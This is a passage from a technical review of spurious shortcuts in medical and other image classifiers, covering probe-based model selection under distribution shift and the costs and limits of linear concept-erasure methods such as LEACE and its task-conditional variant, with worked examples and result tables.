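The encoder is the same in each pair, so any probe would give the same result. Yet restoration raised the new head's shortcut errors by only 4 points on SpuCoDogs and lowered them on the other two datasets. These models still encode the shortcut strongly, but this particular shift does little to bring it back through the new head.

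On CelebA, the new head lowered worst-group accuracy on ordinary faces by 31 points, a larger drop than restoration had caused for most of the other corrections. Restoring the association then raised it from 50.6% to 71.1%. A head insensitive to the direction would have scored the same on both versions, so this one still relies on the direction, in a way that happens to help when the trace is exaggerated. It might well score below 50.6% if the trace became weaker. The new heads were also tested along the same directions they had trained on, so a developer can learn little from the test about a stamp that moves the features in some other direction.

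Lu and Ji acknowledge that a small fall under their test means only that this one procedure doesn't easily bring the shortcut back, and that nonlinear changes to the features might still do so. The test can show that a correction is dangerous, but it can't certify that a correction is safe, because that would require the equation at the start of this section to hold on photographs nobody has taken yet.

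### Choosing a model for a hospital nobody has tested

Developers often cannot obtain photographs from the next hospital, so they may be tempted to use the encoding as a warning sign. The best-known evidence for this comes from chest X-rays. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four findings, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and race combined with sex), and six training methods with different settings. For each network, they measured how well a linear probe could predict the attribute from the frozen features. They also measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease.

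Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not use what it encodes, and some training settings may simply strengthen both the encoding and the gaps.

They then tested the networks, without retraining, on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy on the original collection predicted accuracy on the others quite well, but fairness on the original did not predict fairness on the others well. Of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation between the fairness gap on the original collection and the gap on the others, and three more had only a weak positive one.

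In one example, a network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 points. On X-rays from Boston, with the network's weights unchanged, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. It is unclear whether the shortcut had returned, because the researchers could not change a patient's sex in an X-ray and compare the scores. Women's X-rays may have differed more between the two hospitals than men's.

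Yang and colleagues next compared eight rules for choosing among networks with good overall accuracy, using only home data. For each of 42 combinations of new dataset, finding and attribute, they measured how much larger the chosen network's fairness gap was than that of the best available network. Choosing the network whose features revealed the least about the attribute worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at home. The best training method was DANN, which trains the encoder against a second network trained to predict the attribute from the encoder's features.

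They report a $p$-value of about $10^{-93}$ for the first comparison. With 42 results per rule, the rank test they used cannot give a $p$-value below about $10^{-24}$, so they must have computed it from more values, presumably their 1,000 random resamples of the same results. The 42 combinations also share networks and patients, so their results are not independent. The advantage may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported $p$-value suggests.

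The published version, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), also compares the collections. Both the images and the frequency of findings differed significantly between sites. For example, 40% of the Boston X-rays had no finding, compared with only 10% of the Stanford ones. A network that does better at a new site could therefore be handling a different mix of findings, a different machine, or both.

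Their result doesn't contradict Lu and Ji's, because probe accuracy can guide a choice between models only if the models differ in it. DANN and related methods change how much a probe can recover from an encoder, and the 3,456 networks varied in this, but Lu and Ji's corrections all left it within about a point of where it started.

Later studies have narrowed the claim. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) did 660 training runs on five sets of medical images, covering chest X-rays, skin lesions and photographs of the retina. They biased the training data against one group by leaving out some of the group's images, corrupting the images, or corrupting the labels. They then trained networks with and without a method that removes group information, and tested both on unbiased data.

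Removing group information improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to recognise from them. In the other cases it did little or made accuracy worse. Of these cases, leaving out images is the closest to the date stamp, because it makes the disease more common in one group. The lesion classifier meets the second condition, since a stamp is very easy to recognise, but not the first.

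Parikh and colleagues offer a different explanation for earlier successes. In their experiments, most methods for removing demographic information did not remove it fully. They suggest that the benefits others reported came from this partial removal, which would act as a mild constraint on training. They also suggest that complete removal would have done harm where the disease is more common in one group. If so, encoding less demographic information helps only up to a point, and choosing the network that encodes the least could go past it.

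Askari and Golnari did find smaller age gaps after erasing demographic information, but they tested their models on other patients from the same collections. None of these three studies repeated the decisive step of choosing a network by how little demographic information it encodes and then testing it on data from a hospital not used in training. The claim that a weaker encoding protects a model under distribution shift still rests mainly on one large set of networks trained to read chest X-rays.

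## Can the encoding be removed, and what does removal cost?

A developer who sees a readable stamp as a risk may want to remove it from the lesion classifier's features. Concept erasure does this by transforming the features between the encoder and the head. The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023).

### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

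A linear probe gives each photograph a score $w \cdot z + b$, and training picks $w$ and $b$ to make the average loss small. Suppose stamped and unstamped photographs have the same average features, $m$. The usual losses are convex, so replacing each photograph's score with its group's average score cannot raise the average loss. Both groups have the average score $w \cdot m + b$, so every photograph now has the same score. Therefore, for any linear probe, some constant guess does at least as well. If the two groups' average features differ, a probe with a small weight along their difference beats the best constant guess.

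Let $a$ be 1 for a stamped photograph and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the share of stamped ones, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average features with and without a stamp. Then

$$c = \mathrm{Cov}(z, a) = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Equal averages and zero covariance are therefore the same condition, and an eraser only has to bring $c$ to zero. For a single yes-or-no artifact, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$r(z) = z - \frac{g \cdot (z - \mu)}{g \cdot c}\, c, \qquad g = \Sigma^{-1} c$$

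where $\mu$ is the average of all features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Up to scale, $g \cdot (z - \mu)$ is the best least-squares prediction of the stamp from the features. LEACE slides each photograph along $c$ until that prediction is the same for all of them.

Other transformations also bring $c$ to zero, including P-ClArC when it uses the covariance-based direction that Dreyer and colleagues prefer. Belrose and colleagues prove that, of all the linear transformations (with a constant shift) that do this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the features. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's features, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The older iterative method that Elazar and colleagues had used removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

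### An example with two features

Suppose the encoder has only two features. The first, $x_1$, describes the lesion and averages +1 for melanomas and −1 for moles. The second, $x_2$, describes the stamp and averages +1 with a stamp and −1 without. Both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the photographs show melanomas, half have stamps, and 90% are either stamped melanomas or unstamped moles, so the correlation between stamp and melanoma is 0.8. A head that uses only $x_1$ gets 97.7% of the diagnoses right.

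The stamped photographs average (0.8, 1) and the unstamped ones average (−0.8, −1). The two groups differ in the lesion feature as well as the stamp because most stamped photographs show melanomas. So $c$ points along (0.8, 1), and LEACE removes part of the lesion feature along with the stamp. Only the combination $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ remains.

| Photograph | Share | Average features before | After LEACE | $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ |
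|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped melanoma | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.05) | 0.2 |
| Unstamped mole | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.16, 0.05) | −0.2 |
| Unstamped melanoma | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.43, −0.47) | 1.8 |
| Stamped mole | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.43, 0.47) | −1.8 |

After erasure, the features of the two common kinds of photograph overlap almost completely. A head trained on the erased features classifies 62% of these photographs correctly, and 66% of all photographs. The loss is smaller when the correlation between stamp and diagnosis is weaker. Accuracy would be 86% if they agreed in 75% of photographs, and 96% if they agreed in 60%.

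The erasure also makes the model rely on the stamp in a new way. Printing a stamp raises $x_2$ by 2 and so lowers $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ by 1.6, which makes the new head less likely to report a melanoma. A linear probe trained on all the photographs does not detect the stamp despite this effect, although one trained only on melanomas, half of them stamped, would detect it with 89% accuracy.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

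He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. Let $q$ be the share of melanomas, $s_1$ and $s_0$ the shares of melanomas and moles with a stamp, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average features of each diagnosis, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances of features and stamp within each diagnosis. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z, a) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(s_1 - s_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

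LEACE sets the left side to zero. If stamps are more common on melanoma photographs and the diagnoses still differ in their average features, the last term is not zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ cannot both be zero. An eraser therefore cannot hide the stamp from linear probes both across all photographs and within each diagnosis without also destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis.

They propose changing the target with task-conditional LEACE, which removes $c_0$ and $c_1$ and leaves the last term alone. In the two-feature example, both $c_0$ and $c_1$ point along (0, 1), so the method removes the stamp and keeps the whole lesion feature.

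He and colleagues tested both versions on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. They wanted to protect privacy, since a tube reveals past treatment, but tubes are also a well-known shortcut for such classifiers. In these data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The features came from RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder trained on chest X-rays. All the figures below are AUCs.

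| | Original features | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, better of linear and neural probes | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear head's performance by 0.176 and produced the same reversal as in the example. On the original features, the head separated treated collapsed lungs from images with neither condition better than it separated untreated ones, by 0.063. After LEACE, it separated the treated ones worse, by 0.194. With the task-conditional version, it again separated them slightly better, by 0.033. Part of this remaining advantage could come from a shortcut that is still there, and part from doctors treating the more obvious cases.

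The neural network lost little performance because the information was still there in nonlinear form, which is also why the neural probe could still find the tube. LEACE protects linear classifiers, and most of the performance loss also occurs in them.

Erasure reduced performance much less on 85 pairs of celebrity-face attributes, most of them only weakly correlated. For linear heads, the part of the loss that comes from comparing people with and without the erased attribute averaged 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the encoder, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly correlated third of pairs. He and colleagues could predict this part from the original features with an average error of about 0.003, so a developer can estimate most of the loss before erasing anything. The task-conditional version helped mainly in the strongly correlated pairs, and its advantage over all 85 was not statistically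 significant after their correction for multiple tests.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It also hides the artifact from linear probes, but keeps more of the task signal by leaving the covariance between the features and the diagnosis unchanged. However, they prove that any two erasers that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions when a linear head is retrained without a penalty on its weights. In the example, both erasers leave only $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$, and SPLICE only rescales it, including the noise. On the chest tubes, He and colleagues found that the two erasers differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear heads. SPLICE can help when the head is left unchanged, or when training penalises large weights.

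*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the artifact's direction and the task's direction together and assumes that they are perpendicular, so the estimated artifact direction contains no part of the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters point out that such methods keep more task information but no longer guarantee that linear probes cannot recover the artifact.

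### When a probe chooses what to remove

The older iterative method removes the direction that a trained probe relies on. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows why this is often the wrong direction to remove. A probe trained to detect the stamp may use the lesion feature even if the stamp feature alone identifies every stamped photograph.

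Their proof concerns probes that separate the two groups by the widest possible margin. Suppose the stamped photograph closest to the boundary lies at (0.5, 1) and the closest unstamped one at (−0.5, −1). A probe that uses only the stamp leaves a margin of 1 on each side. Tilting it towards the lesion feature widens the margin to 1.12, so training produces the tilted probe, as long as no other photograph lies closer to the tilted boundary. Projecting out the tilted direction mixes the two features, and later rounds of projection can't separate them again.

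Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers that could not have learned the shortcut, because the concept never varied in their training examples. Removing the concept should have left these classifiers unchanged. In one task, the classifier had to say whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy fell to chance (50%) over successive rounds of removal, and it fell faster when length and label were more strongly correlated in the removal data. The same happened when a classifier had to say whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept was the presence of negation words, except when negation and label were uncorrelated.

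Stopping early did not solve the problem. When length and label agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round of removal. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal, so the procedure had introduced a shortcut into a previously clean classifier.

Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial training. This family of methods includes DANN, which performed best in the X-ray study by Yang and colleagues. On three of the four datasets, adversarial training barely reduced reliance on the concept, and in one test it made a clean classifier start using the concept. Kumar and colleagues recommend applying any removal method to a clean classifier first, to check that the classifier doesn't start using the artifact. The lesion classifier's developer could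 run this check on a model that was never biased.

LEACE avoids repeated projections and the quirks of a trained probe. But it computes its direction from averages, and in the example those averages also differ in the lesion feature.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE only makes the averages equal, so a nonlinear probe can still use any other difference. In the two-feature example, very high values of $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ usually belong to unstamped melanomas, while moderately positive ones usually belong to stamped melanomas. A probe with several cut-offs would detect the stamp 61% of the time without knowing the diagnosis. On the celebrity faces, He and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 for linear probes on new images after LEACE, but 0.86 to 0.90 for small neural networks.

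Newer methods also try to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of small encoders to gradually reduce a general measure of statistical dependence on the attribute, while rewarding dependence on the task label at each step. They report that earlier nonlinear methods, even those that fine-tune the whole language model, leave the attribute partly recoverable. In their experiments, erasure did less damage to features from more capable models, which separate the attribute from the task better. In *MANCE*, Avitan (2026) keeps each change within the region where natural features lie, to preserve related information.

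When the artifact is correlated with the diagnosis, no algorithm can erase it completely and keep all the information about the diagnosis. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if no probe can recover the artifact from the features, the features can keep at most the information that the artifact doesn't provide. If the original features recorded only the diagnosis, they would carry one bit per photograph, and at most 0.47 bits could survive erasure if stamp and diagnosis agreed 90% of the time. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the features is computationally infeasible unless the developer knows in detail how the data arise.

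Retraining the classifier can also bring back some of the bias. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's features of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased features, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

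Erasure at the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged. If the head is linear, the developer could get exactly the same predictions by changing only the head, because if $P$ is the matrix of the erasing transformation, the head's score is $w \cdot (Pz)$ plus a constant, which equals $(P^\top w) \cdot z$ plus a constant. As with P-ClArC, the erasure therefore protects the next team only if that team keeps the transformation below its new head.

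To remove a concept from every layer, Belrose and colleagues erase it at the first layer, pass the erased features to the next, and repeat through the last. When they erased parts of speech from language models this way, prediction error in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The models evidently depend on grammar, and a network that depends on the erased concept will perform much worse after this treatment. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that most erasure methods fit one direction for a whole dataset at one fixed layer. Such a transformation can miss a new camera's stamp, which has a different trace.

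The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to fit the transformation. For Waterbirds, LEACE would have to estimate how 2,048 features vary together from 4,795 images, so the background would probably still be partly readable from the features of new images.

Full fine-tuning weakens the protection further, because the model can learn to encode the stamp in a new way that the fixed transformation doesn't remove. An erased concept can return even when the fine-tuning data doesn't include it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated logical clauses moved the weights almost directly back towards their values before the erasure.

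### Erasing sex, race and age from chest X-ray features

Askari and Golnari tested whether erasure changes the decisions of classifiers that nobody had deliberately biased. They took frozen features of X-rays from 15,000 CheXpert patients and used LEACE to erase sex, race and age group together. They then trained new heads on the erased features and compared them with heads trained on the originals. The two encoders were RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and their captions. Their probes give these AUCs:

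| Encoder | Probe | Age, before and after | Race, before and after | Sex, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Linear | 0.746, 0.442 | 0.704, 0.512 | 0.893, 0.564 |
| BiomedCLIP | Neural network | 0.820, 0.561 | 0.683, 0.591 | 0.914, 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.872, 0.511 | 0.802, 0.541 | 0.998, 0.683 |
| RAD-DINO | Neural network | 0.853, 0.692 | 0.804, 0.666 | 0.998, 0.994 |

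The linear probe could still partly detect sex, possibly because Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to single images but ran the probes on each patient's average. The neural network detected sex in the RAD-DINO features almost as well as before LEACE.

Erasure narrowed the gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group in underdiagnosis, which is how often a model calls a sick patient healthy. On the BiomedCLIP features, the rate for patients under 40 was 0.167 higher before erasure and 0.054 higher after. On RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 0.136 to 0.101. The average AUC for detecting disease fell by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO. Erasure did not make it harder to tell whether a patient had been in the training data.

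The heads had probably been using some of the erased information. Young patients are more often healthy, so a head can use age information to improve its predictions by predicting "healthy" more often for them. Consistent with this, the gap fell by two thirds on BiomedCLIP, where the neural probe for age dropped close to chance, but by only a quarter on RAD-DINO, where the probe still reached 0.692. The underdiagnosis figures come from neural-network heads, which could use any nonlinear information that remained.

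The experiment can't separate age from disease features correlated with age, because LEACE removes some of both. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap changed from −0.027 to +0.035, so the model went from missing these patients slightly less often than the largest group to missing them more often. This resembles the reversal in the chest-tube data. A gap can also shrink because the comparison group does worse.

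The evidence for race is weaker. The gap between Black and White patients on BiomedCLIP fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. All the intervals are based on three training runs. Askari and Golnari also fitted LEACE to all the patients, including the test patients, because they wanted to analyse the models rather than propose a way to correct them.

### Comparing the two costs

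In the two-feature example, suppose another team trains a new linear head by least squares on photographs where the stamp and the diagnosis agree 90% of the time.

| Features the team receives | Accuracy where stamp and diagnosis agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the stamp encoded | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| After LEACE fitted to the biased photographs | 62.3% | 99.8% |
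| After LEACE fitted to photographs stamped at random | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The team loses about 8 points on the rare combinations by leaving the encoding in place, and 35 points on the common ones by erasing it carelessly. The last row avoids both losses because random stamps are unrelated to the diagnosis. The two averages then differ only by the stamp's own trace $v$, so LEACE removes only that. At a hospital with the old correlation, a probe on these features would still predict the stamp correctly 88% of the time, from the diagnosis.

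For the corrected lesion classifier itself, this kind of erasure can be free. LEACE subtracts some multiple $k$ of $v$ from each photograph's features, so the head's score becomes

$$w \cdot (z - k v) = w \cdot z - k\,(w \cdot v)$$

If the correction has already brought $w \cdot v$ to zero, removing the encoding changes no scores. In that case, any accuracy lost because the stamp's trace overlaps with the lesion features was already lost in the correction. In practice, Deep Feature Reweighting seldom brings reliance to zero and the trace varies between photographs, so removing the encoding would change some scores.

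A developer can print a stamp on any photograph but cannot change a patient's age or remove a chest tube. For features that can't be edited, the nearest substitute is the task-conditional version, which needs enough examples of the rare combinations. He et al. had only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung to estimate one of its two directions among 768 features. Within that group, a linear probe found the tube more easily after the task-conditional version than after ordinary LEACE (0.651 against 0.608).

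The measured loss in AUC from removal ranges from 0.01 for erasing demographics to 0.176 for the linear head on chest tubes. The measured harm from leaving an encoding in place depends on what the next team does. On the encoders that Deng and colleagues corrected, new heads for hair colour were about half as accurate on the worst group when trained on biased data as when trained on balanced data. A kept encoding mainly harms teams whose data are biased, whereas erasure removes the direction for everyone who uses the encoder, including anyone whose task needs it, such as recognising digital clocks.
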